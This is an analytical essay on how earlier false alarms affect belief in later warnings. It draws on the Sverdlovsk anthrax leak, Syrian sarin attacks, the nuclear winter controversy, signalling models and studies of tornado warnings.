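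The Soviet government replied within days that people had eaten illegally sold meat from sick animals. In April 1988, Soviet doctors presented a much fuller version of this account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, on a tour Matthew Meselson had arranged. They attributed the outbreak to 29 tons of badly sterilised bone meal that farmers had fed to their animals. They reported 96 patients, 64 of whom had died, and showed colour slides of damaged intestines.

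Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called this account "plausible and consistent with what is known" from earlier outbreaks. The region had a long history of anthrax in livestock, with 35 recorded outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. In 1927, contaminated sausage had probably killed 27 people in another Soviet city, Yaroslavl. Donald Ellis, an American scientist who arrived in Sverdlovsk in mid-April 1979, noticed nothing unusual.

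The timing of the cases also seemed to support the bad-meat explanation. Textbooks said that people fell ill within about a week of inhaling anthrax, as Meselson recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, but new patients had appeared for six weeks. A cloud of spores would have passed quickly, but people could have kept bad meat in their refrigerators and eaten it later. American analysts made the same assumption about incubation, so they proposed that the later deaths came from eating cattle that the cloud had also infected.

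### A map of the wind

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the American charge was true, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". He gave few details, and the chairman of his own disarmament committee then expressed doubt. A sceptic could also have pointed out that Yeltsin gained by exposing the old regime.

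*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) provided better evidence. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but the researchers obtained a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had compiled to compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and gathered information on nine survivors. The interviewers asked where each person had been before falling ill. The team also read gravestones and the notes from 42 autopsies.

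They then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Of these locations, 57 were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. The other nine patients lived and worked outside the strip, but five of them had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Animals had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

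The team compared this line with weather records from the city's airport. Between the start of the reserve classes and the first illness, the wind had blown along it only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, winds from that direction made up fewer than 2 per cent of the readings. The researchers concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day.

Spores inhaled on a single day, 2 April, could now explain the six weeks of cases. Counting from that day, the fatal cases most often began after nine or ten days, and the slowest after 43. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks, but the estimate for humans rested on very little data.

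Other facts looked different on the map. The Soviet doctors had said that a ceramics factory had a cluster of patients because it sold infected meat to its workers, but the factory lay directly downwind of the base. In 1980 Meselson had noticed that four villages with sick animals were in a straight line, and thought the highway might be the cause.

The study showed that a military laboratory had released the spores, but not what the laboratory was doing with them. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from lawful defensive research. American weapons specialists thought pounds must have escaped, and one of them recalled they "hooted" when Meselson presented the figure. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, supported the specialists, saying Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial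 scale. The Russian military has not accepted that there was a leak. In 1998 one of its generals said, based on his computer analysis, that sabotage meant to discredit the institute was more likely.

### How much of the doubt came from yellow rain?

The clearest sign that a true warning was discounted is an editorial that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) printed above Meselson's 1988 article. It said the government "mechanically repeated" both the yellow rain charge and its version of Sverdlovsk every year, without facing the evidence against them. The editorial thus presented the false charge about yellow rain and the true one about Sverdlovsk as examples of the same bad habit. Wampler and Blanton think the failure of the yellow rain charge probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, because both charges came from the same intelligence agencies.

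But yellow rain cannot have started those doubts about Sverdlovsk. Meselson advised the CIA on the case in 1980 and recorded his impressions in a memorandum that April, seventeen months before Alexander Haig announced the toxin charge. He based his doubts on the incubation of anthrax and the quality of second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and these reasons would have applied no matter who made the accusation.

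Meselson now says that he was only reporting what the Soviet doctors had told him, and that he should have made clear that he did not necessarily believe it. But the 1988 article went further, saying that more Soviet data could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". Whatever effect yellow rain had on his opinion of the CIA, he kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk to check its claim, and he changed his mind when he got there and saw the evidence.

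### The programme behind the leak

Western scientists and officials also doubted that the Soviet Union had a large germ-weapons programme. Christopher Davis, who had worked on the subject in British defence intelligence, blames mistakes that had little to do with false alarms in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999). After the United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969 and the BWC followed in 1972, Western governments cut budgets, closed intelligence desks and lost the staff who understood the weapons. Many people also assumed that the Americans had abandoned germ weapons because they did not work, so the Soviets would not bother with them. The American weapons had worked well. Davis adds that officials preoccupied with nuclear missiles thought only "the size of the bang" mattered.

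In PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis recalls that academics poured "cold water" on worries about Sverdlovsk, Afghanistan and South-East Asia. The reports from Afghanistan and South-East Asia concerned yellow rain, so academics had heard the true charge about Sverdlovsk alongside a false one. A 1984 *Wall Street Journal* series made this worse by linking another warning to yellow rain in its title, "Beyond 'Yellow Rain'". The series warned that Soviet scientists were using genetic engineering to develop new germ weapons and named Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, as the main figure. One letter to the editor objected that laboratories in many other countries did similar work. Davis later described Ovchinnikov as the Soviet programme's chief scientific supporter.

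The Reagan administration's public charges about the Soviet germ-weapons programme understated it, though the administration had been accused of exaggerating. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid weapons research behind vaccine and biotechnology work. By Davis's estimate it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, and the defence ministry's own germ-weapons sites employed another 15,000. Missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985. Alibek, who defected in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax.

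The British and American governments believed Pasechnik, though they were slow to confront Moscow. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) notes that Bush did not raise the subject when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta in December 1989, when Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening position at home were also pressing. The two countries' ambassadors protested formally on 14 May 1990. The Soviet leadership decided to keep up the cover story, and that August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, used talking points that included "We have no biological weapons."

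In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. Davis, a team member, asked about dents in the steel door of a chamber where he believed germs had been tested with explosives. His hosts said the door had fitted badly and workmen had used a hammer on it.

### Ghouta and the vote in London

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,400 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. The United States and Britain blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad, which denied responsibility. Vladimir Putin wrote in the *New York Times* that there was every reason to believe the rebels had carried out the attack to provoke foreign intervention.

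Doubters had some reasonable grounds. UN inspectors had arrived in Damascus three days earlier to look into previous reports of gas, which made it an odd moment for Assad to order a large attack. The American journalist Seymour Hersh accused the Obama administration of leaving out intelligence that a rebel group, the al-Nusra Front, could make sarin. Early reconstructions had traced the rockets to an army base about nine kilometres away, but two American weapons experts, Theodore Postol and Richard Lloyd, calculated that the larger type could fly only about two kilometres. The British blogger Eliot Higgins answered that government troops were operating within that distance too. In September the UN inspectors reported clear evidence of sarin rockets, but they had no mandate to say who had fired them.

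The House of Commons debated military action on 29 August, before the inspectors had reported. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. Prime Minister David Cameron conceded that Iraq had poisoned public opinion and that nobody could be completely certain who was to blame. The Labour opposition wanted to wait for the inspectors and see "compelling evidence". Cameron's motion accepted the use of force in principle but promised another vote before British forces took part. It lost by 285 to 272. Labour's amendment, which also left open the use of force, lost by a wider margin.

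The memory of Iraq gave members reason to distrust a prime minister who cited intelligence. It also reminded them that a war could last for years and kill many thousands of people. They would have feared this even if Iraq's weapons had existed, so the fear is not a case of discounting the warning. Which concern mattered more cannot be determined from the vote, because members who believed Cameron but feared a long war voted the same way as those who thought the charge was false.

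Pollsters can separate these views by asking about each one. In a CNN poll of September 2013, about eight in ten Americans thought that Assad's government had gassed its own people, yet nearly six in ten wanted Congress to refuse to authorize a strike. Even if everyone who doubted the charge also opposed the strike, about two-thirds of the opponents must have believed it, and most of them were objecting to another war.

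Other governments also acted on the charge without fighting. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to ward off American airstrikes (Associated Press, 2026), under a plan that Washington and Moscow had negotiated. It declared 1,300 tons of chemicals for destruction. Russia therefore helped disarm Assad while denying that he had used chemical weapons.

### Khan Sheikhoun and the hidden stocks

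On 4 April 2017 sarin killed about 100 people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun. Assad called the attack a fabrication, while Russia said that Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel store of chemical weapons. The two accounts contradicted each other, because Russia's accepted that people had been poisoned and Assad's did not. The United States believed that the Syrian government was responsible and within three days fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airbase. In October a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, held the Syrian government responsible. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

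Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, was among the American doubters. The Pandora Report says she denied that the Syrian air force had dropped a sarin bomb on the town.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and files to the OPCW. In late May 2026 it announced a hidden store of chemical weapons. According to the Pandora Report, the store held more than 50 bombs of the type used at Khan Sheikhoun and more than 20 rockets of the type used at Ghouta, along with ingredients for sarin and a chemical that stabilises it. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, says OPCW inspectors found it with the government's help. The OPCW thinks as many as 100 sites still need inspection, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*.

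The weapons prove that Assad's government lied in its declaration, as the OPCW had long suspected. They do not directly show who fired the rockets in 2013, but they make it much harder to argue that the rockets were a rebel invention. Syria's new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, once led the al-Nusra Front, the group that Hersh had treated as a suspect, so he has an interest in proving Assad guilty. The inspectors' own examination of the weapons is therefore stronger evidence than the government's announcement. UN News (2026) reported that Syria's envoy told the UN Security Council his government had also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, which inspectors can compare with the weapons.

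Russia remained unconvinced. In UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), its delegate says that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and asks for a "depoliticised" examination. Russia was Assad's main military ally and had rejected earlier findings against him, so the false alarm over Iraq's weapons isn't needed to explain its doubts.

### Nuclear winter and the KGB

Opponents have also dismissed scientific warnings of *nuclear winter* as Soviet propaganda. Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool the Earth and ruin harvests. Unlike the charges about Sverdlovsk and Syria, it isn't an accusation against a particular state, and nobody can fully confirm it without a nuclear war.

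The idea of nuclear winter grew out of work on the ozone layer. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen and the American chemist John Birks were studying how nuclear explosions would affect the atmosphere when they thought of the smoke from fires. Their quick calculations showed that the smoke could absorb a large share of the sunlight, and they published the result in 1982 in *Ambio*, a Swedish journal. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a model of the resulting cooling in *Science*. Their study became known as TTAPS, from their initials.

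The claim that the KGB invented nuclear winter comes mainly from Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000 and told his story in *Comrade J*, a book by the journalist Pete Earley. The blog post *Higher education and national security* (2011) quotes the relevant passages. Tretyakov said that Soviet scientists falsely claimed to have modelled how much dirt and debris a nuclear attack in Germany would throw into the air, and that the KGB spread the result through covert channels instead of a scientific journal. He also said that "no one in Moscow ever believed" in nuclear winter.

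Tretyakov's account was secondhand. The British science writer Matt Ridley, who takes the claim seriously, says Tretyakov relied on what colleagues told him and on research at the KGB's training school. Intelligence officers like to exaggerate their successes, as the Stasi's part in the AIDS story showed, and a training school is a likely place for exaggerated stories. Historians of the AIDS campaign have the KGB's own telegrams, but no comparable document about nuclear winter has become public.

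The story also fits poorly with the science. It concerns dirt blasted into the air, while Crutzen and Birks wrote about smoke from fires and did not need Soviet help to reach the idea. In the mid-1980s, American intelligence thought Soviet leaders were undecided rather than cynical. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* said that senior leaders knew of the research and that the foreign minister had reportedly been briefed, but that the evidence was "not yet convincing".

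The Soviet scientists Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov were among the first to simulate nuclear winter with a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere. Aleksandrov had worked with American researchers and used their computers. The model was crude, and until 1985 it contained errors about how much sunlight the smoke would absorb. Soviet spokesmen said that their scientists had independently confirmed the American findings, but the Soviet models borrowed American assumptions about smoke and fires. Models that share assumptions tend to agree, so the Soviet results added little support.

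Moscow exploited the warning to attack American nuclear plans. American officials in turn attacked Aleksandrov, who disappeared in Madrid in 1985. A Pentagon report called his model outdated and said it was hard to tell the researcher from the activist, according to il manifesto's *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions*.

A government will promote a scientific result that helps it whether the result is true or false, so the promotion is poor evidence either way. Such promotion is a reason to check work that only Soviet scientists had done. But other researchers could examine and rerun the calculations, which nobody could do with the charge that the Pentagon had made AIDS. In 2007 Stenchikov, by then working in the United States, and two American colleagues used a modern climate model and found that a full-scale nuclear war could cool the planet by an average of seven or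 eight degrees Celsius. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little smoke would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Critics objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel for the fires. The disagreement is about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and the KGB's files would not help resolve it.

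Some officials still treat the warning of nuclear winter as a hoax. In 2025 the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* described the theory as part of a KGB disinformation operation and warned that Russia planned to revive fears of nuclear winter in the West.

### What a list of confirmed warnings leaves out

The charges about Sverdlovsk and Syria appear here because somebody eventually confirmed them. In both cases the strongest evidence became available only after the accused government had fallen. The American government also says that Russia and North Korea have offensive germ-weapons programmes today, which both deny. If that is true, and other governments doubt it because of Iraq, it belongs with these cases, but it can't be counted until somebody confirms it.

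True warnings that people believed are also easy to overlook. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed delegates a photograph of a bomber that he said had belonged to Cuban defectors. He did not know that the CIA had painted it to look Cuban. Eighteen months later he showed the Security Council photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. These were genuine and good evidence, and America's allies accepted them even though the Soviet ambassador reminded the Council of the earlier picture.

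Even when people doubted a warning, it is hard to tell how much earlier false alarms contributed to their doubt. Meselson's dated memorandum and the CNN poll are exceptions. A British member of Parliament in 2013 might have distrusted the intelligence, feared a long war, doubted that missiles would help and wanted to defeat Cameron, without necessarily knowing which reason was decisive.

A fair count would start with every weapons charge that governments made over some period, including those still unresolved, and record who believed each one at the time and why. It would need to include false alarms that governments rightly rejected, because a list of true warnings would leave out any case in which the memory of Iraq led a government to ask for better evidence and so kept it from acting on a false charge.

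## How much should a government believe an alarm raised by a rival?

A government that hears an alarm can't wait for the archives to open. It has to judge how likely the hazard seemed beforehand, and how often this sender raises alarms with and without good cause. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two:

Odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

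Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19.

Suppose a government sees a 5 per cent chance that a certain foreign laboratory makes weapons. A careful rival accuses 80 per cent of laboratories that make weapons and 4 per cent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20, so an accusation changes the odds from 1 to 19 into 20 to 19, a chance of about 51 per cent. A careless rival also accuses 80 per cent of laboratories that make weapons, but accuses 60 per cent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.33, and an accusation raises the chance to about 6.6 per cent.

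Among 1,000 such laboratories, 50 make weapons and 950 don't. Each accuser denounces 40 of the 50. The careful one also denounces 38 innocent laboratories, so about half of its 78 alarms are true. The careless one denounces 570 innocent laboratories, so only 40 of its 610 alarms are true. When the careful accuser doesn't denounce a laboratory, the chance that it makes weapons also falls, from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

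In practice nobody knows these rates. Historians can list a government's false alarms, but they can't easily count the times it could have raised one and held back. The rates also vary with the situation, since a government may be careful in its warnings about epidemics and reckless in its warnings about a country it plans to invade.

A second careful accuser with its own evidence would multiply the odds by 20 again, raising the probability to about 95 per cent. A second accuser that only repeated the first one's source would add almost nothing. For example, an ally that repeated Curveball's story about germ factories on lorries would not have made the story any more likely to be true.

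### Doubting an alarm without ignoring it

Whether a government should act on an alarm depends on the cost of acting as well as the chance of a hazard. Suppose that checking the laboratory costs one sixteenth of the loss the check would avert. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of a hazard is above one in sixteen, or 6.25 per cent. At 5 per cent, the government should leave the laboratory alone. The careless accuser's alarm raises the chance to 6.6 per cent, just enough to justify a check, so the government should not ignore the alarm even if it discounts it. Matthew Meselson doubted the American charge about Sverdlovsk but kept asking to go there and look.

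In this example, checking the careless accuser's alarm is only narrowly justified, and it would not be if that accuser denounced more than about 63 per cent of innocent laboratories. The calculation assumes that a check always finds the hazard in time. If it did so only half the time, the threshold for checking would double to 12.5 per cent, and only the careful accuser's alarm would meet it.

A government needs to be more confident that an alarm is true before it responds drastically. If a response would itself cause half the loss it would prevent, it is worthwhile only when the alarm is more than 50 per cent likely to be true, a level that even the careful accuser's alarm barely reaches. The same logic supports Jonathan Tucker's rule, proposed after the yellow rain allegations, that an accuser needs more proof to ask for sanctions than for an inspection.

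### When talk costs nothing

A government chooses when to raise an alarm, but these examples assume the accuser's habits are fixed. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when sending them carries no direct penalty and the receiver cannot verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as how severe a hazard is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the receiver chooses how strongly to respond. The sender wants a somewhat stronger response than the receiver would choose if it knew the truth, and both sides know this.

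In this model, the sender cannot credibly report the exact severity. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add a few points, and the receiver would learn to subtract them. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender can reveal only the range in which the severity lies. In a *Corrigendum* to the paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

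In a simple version of the model, every severity from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred response, and the sender always wants a response 10 points higher than the receiver does. The sender can then credibly distinguish only two levels, below 30 and above 30, and the receiver responds with the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. A sender who sees a severity of exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the sender wants a response 25 or more points higher, no dividing line is credible, and its messages give the receiver no information.

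In this example, "minor" covers 30 points and "serious" covers 70, so a sender with a reason to exaggerate is more precise when it calls a hazard minor.

*Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of such models, describes a stricter limit. Messages that involve no expense or risk to send carry no information if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. A government is in this position if it wants its rival isolated regardless of what is in the laboratory. Communication can also fail when the two sides want exactly the same thing, because a receiver who expects meaningless messages ignores them all, and the sender then has no reason to choose its words with care.

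Evidence that nobody can forge is different, because a government can also learn from a rival's decision to withhold it. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove a skill by playing. The best pianist will play, the next best will then play to avoid looking worse than they are, and so on, until refusing to play suggests that a person has little skill. By this reasoning, an accuser that keeps its evidence secret probably has weak evidence. But an intelligence service may keep strong evidence secret to protect a spy, so its secrecy reveals less than a pianist's refusal to play.

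### Hazards that threaten both sides

When a hazard would also hurt the sender, the two sides' interests are closer, so the sender's alarm is more informative even if it is backed with nothing but words. A government that shares a river or a border with the receiver has little to gain from a false panic about an epidemic, because the panic would shut its own markets too. In the numerical example, if the sender wants only 5 points more than the receiver instead of 10, it can credibly distinguish three levels of severity: below about 13, from 13 to 47, and above 47.

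But the model compares the responses that the two sides want, not how much each would suffer. Nuclear winter would have harmed both superpowers, yet Moscow used the warning against American nuclear plans in particular. A rival has reason to exaggerate even a shared danger if it wants the receiver to bear the whole burden of a precaution. Its warning deserves more weight if it asks for a measure that would burden both sides equally.

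### How a sender builds and spends credibility

A government often doesn't know whether an accuser is careful or careless. Suppose, in the laboratory example, that it thinks the two are equally likely. An alarm then raises its estimate of the chance of weapons from 5 per cent to about 12 per cent. If the alarm turns out to be false, the estimated chance that the accuser is careful drops from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent, because careless accusers raise false alarms fifteen times as often as careful ones. The accuser's next alarm would raise the estimated chance of weapons only to about 7 per cent. A cry-wolf effect can therefore be reasonable, though this arithmetic doesn't show how strongly people actually react.

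In this example, the accuser can repair the damage from a false alarm by not accusing innocent laboratories. Each time it holds back, it looks more like the careful kind of accuser, and three such occasions would almost make up for one false alarm. A true alarm would not help, because both kinds of accuser denounce real weapons equally often. However, outsiders rarely notice when a government decides not to make an accusation, so an honest government may struggle to regain trust this way.

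A rival may also give accurate warnings so that a later lie will be believed. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the receiver is unsure of the sender's motives, and the sender becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. At some point, the sender may benefit from using that credibility to lie. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in this line of research: the sender builds trust early, then exploits it, which destroys the trust. A record of accurate warnings is therefore less reassuring when the stakes are unusually high, because a hostile sender would save its lie for such an occasion.

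The early models assumed that a well-meaning adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001) dropped that assumption in *Political Correctness*. If the listener suspects that some advisers are biased towards a certain conclusion, an honest adviser who reaches it may hide it to avoid looking biased. In an earlier draft, Morris (1997) showed that announcing the suspect conclusion lowers the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be right, because biased advisers announce it more often. The honest adviser can still speak up if the decision matters enough, but if it matters too little, the listener learns nothing from the advice.

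An honest government might speak up about a large leak at a rival's weapons laboratory but keep quiet about a small one, for fear of sounding like a propagandist. False alarms could then do harm even if nobody ever dismissed a true warning, because some true warnings would never be made. A historian who looked only at recorded accusations would miss this harm.

### What happens to a state that others catch lying?

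The political scientist Anne Sartori applied the idea of cheap talk to diplomacy in *The Might of the Pen* (2003). In her model, states meet in repeated disputes, and a state loses nothing by the mere act of making a statement. States can still communicate because they have reputations for honesty to protect. A state caught bluffing is less able to communicate, and less likely to get what it wants, in the near future.

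This penalty depends on exposure. Others can see within weeks that a state has backed down from a threat, but a false charge about germ weapons may go unexposed for decades. The Soviet papers on the Korean charges surfaced 45 years after the accusers had used those charges. A leader who expects to be dead or retired by then has little reason to fear for the country's credibility.

The penalty may also be hard to keep up. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines the "fool me once" rule, under which a receiver stops listening to a sender who has lied. In principle, the threat of being ignored can keep a sender honest if the truth eventually comes out. But ignoring the sender also hurts a receiver who has no other source of information, so both sides may prefer to start talking again. A sender who foresees this has less to fear from lying. The paper proves that any equilibrium that survives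 this temptation leaves the receiver worse off than the best equilibrium under strict punishment. A small country that relies on a larger ally's satellites is in roughly this position after the ally has misled it, while a rival with its own satellites can stop listening without losing its only source of information.

*Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith, 2002) compares two versions of a model, one in which a reputation for honesty belongs to the country and one in which it belongs to the leader. In the first, a new leader inherits the old one's record. In the second, citizens have an incentive to remove a leader whom other countries have caught bluffing. The risk of removal gives leaders more to lose from lying, so the model predicts that diplomacy works better when leaders answer to their citizens.

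The House of Commons debate on Syria fits the first version better. David Cameron had not been prime minister during the invasion of Iraq, yet he conceded that Iraq had damaged public trust. But the members of Parliament were judging their own government, and the reputation at stake may have been that of the intelligence services, which remain in place when prime ministers change.

### Do governments judge each other by past conduct?

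All these models assume that governments remember and use what others did before. Some scholars of international relations doubt that they do. In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. By Mercer's account, when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute it to the circumstances, so they don't expect the adversary to back down next time.

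Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and US-Soviet relations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi or American leaders predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. They looked instead at the opponent's military power and how much it cared about the issue.

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied that others judge how much a country cares partly by its past conduct, so a leader who talks only of "interests" may already have taken that conduct into account. They also thought the critics had studied the wrong moment. Leaders concentrate on fresh news during a crisis, and past conduct matters more earlier, when a government decides whether to start a dispute. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for a colony,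 reasoning that a study of only the weeks after the invasion would miss.

To test the argument, they used data on 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, including threats and border violations as well as fighting. They compared countries that had recently given way without using force with countries that had not done so for ten years.

- A country that had given way in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge, after they allowed for how many disputes it was usually involved in.
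- Countries that had only watched the earlier dispute learned from it too. For them, the probability of a challenge rose by about 60 per cent.
- A country that had given way over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Giving way over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and one that was not statistically significant.
- A change of leader made no detectable difference.

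These are correlations, and a single cause, such as a civil war at home, may lead a country both to give way and to attract new challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found an effect when they compared the same pairs of countries over time. That rules out permanent differences between pairs as the explanation, but not a temporary weakness such as a civil war.

The two camps have moved closer since. In War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo noted that Saddam Hussein took the American withdrawal from Lebanon as proof that the United States could not bear casualties. Their critic replied in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that a country's general record probably affects how others see its threats, but still rejected the simpler claim that a state must fight in one place to be believed in another. In *International Reputation with Changing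 Resolve*, Sartori (2016) offered a way to reconcile the findings, arguing that a record has little effect when a state's willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes. A review of newer books, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, reported progress towards agreement that reputation matters under certain conditions.

### From threats to warnings

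This research concerns *resolve*, a state's willingness to risk war, and none of it measures belief in warnings about hazards. A threat concerns what the sender will do, whereas a weapons-hazard allegation concerns what is in somebody else's laboratory, so a false allegation reveals dishonesty or poor judgement, not a reluctance to fight. The critics' alternative to reputation is also less useful here. American military power helped others predict whether the United States would invade Iraq, but it did not help them work out what the aluminium tubes were for. The accuser's interests do help, because they show whether it had a reason to lie.

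The finding about territory probably applies to warnings too, since a record is most informative about similar cases. If so, a false charge about germ weapons should damage the accuser's next charge about germ weapons more than its warning about a missile test. The finding that a new leader doesn't start with a clean slate may also apply, especially where the same agencies supply the evidence. Both are guesses, because neither has been tested on warnings.

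Mercer thought that leaders attribute an opponent's welcome behaviour to circumstance and its unwelcome behaviour to character. His theory predicts that a falsely accused government would remember the accuser as a liar, while the accuser's allies might forgive an honest mistake. Most of the lost trust would then be among governments that had little trust in the accuser to begin with. They might have rejected its next warning anyway because of *reactive devaluation*, a bias against whatever an opponent proposes.

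## Do false alarms measurably weaken the response to later ones?

Theory alone can't establish how strongly people react to false alarms. Much of the evidence comes from people deciding whether to shelter from a tornado, vaccinate their child, or believe a news story. Their situations differ greatly from that of a foreign ministry weighing a charge about germ weapons, but researchers can observe what they do.

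### Tornadoes and icy roads

Weather warnings suit this research because forecasters issue many of them and soon learn whether they were right. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado formed, one struck at another place or time, or nobody could confirm one. The share of warnings that prove false is the *false-alarm ratio*.

The false-alarm ratio varies across the United States, and Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They analysed tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004, allowing for each storm's strength, the length of the advance warning and how often tornadoes struck the area. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, roughly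 the typical gap between an area and the average.

The study's main weakness is that it counted casualties rather than people who ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis missed, such as how quickly people can reach a safe building. Simmons still saw merit in reducing false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning, which also made them more likely to miss a tornado.

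A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of false alarms because the researchers control how many occur. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and advice from a decision aid, and they were penalized heavily if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Some groups received more false alarms than others.

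InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* summarized the experiment, in which 354 participants showed a statistically significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made people more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions. Other laboratory work suggests this is because a flat instruction to act implies a certainty that the forecaster doesn't have, so each false alarm does more damage. The experiment's weakness is its artificial setting, in which nobody's life was at risk and the adviser had no reason to lie.

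Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no sign that a higher rate of false tornado warnings made people less careful. In summer 2016 they surveyed about 4,000 adults in twelve south-eastern US states and used postcodes to match them with five years of local warnings. In the average respondent's county, about 87 per cent of tornado warnings had been false. When respondents rated the frequency of false alarms from 0 to 100, their average answers were only 36 to 39, and the answers had no relation to the local record. The actual rate of false warnings also did not predict whether people said they had taken precautions during a past tornado.

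Respondents who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking precautions, with the odds rising by just under 1 per cent for each extra point on the scale. This appears to be the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, but the cause could run the other way, because people who take shelter at every warning will remember more false alarms.

Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44 per cent said they would be more critical of those warnings. Respondents also reported relief and gratitude when a tornado did not arrive, and no more anger than during the warning.

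All of this rests on what people said about their own behaviour. About 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, which limited the variation in the survey. Its estimates are also imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, half of the data are compatible with anything from a halving to more than a tripling of the odds of taking precautions as the false-alarm ratio goes from 0 to 100 per cent. The survey therefore doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect of some size.

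### Why the weather studies disagree

Other surveys that Lim and colleagues discuss also have mixed results. In one survey of 804 people in counties with recent tornado warnings, those in counties with higher actual false-alarm ratios were less likely to take precautions, but they did not perceive more false alarms. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues found. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond to later warnings.

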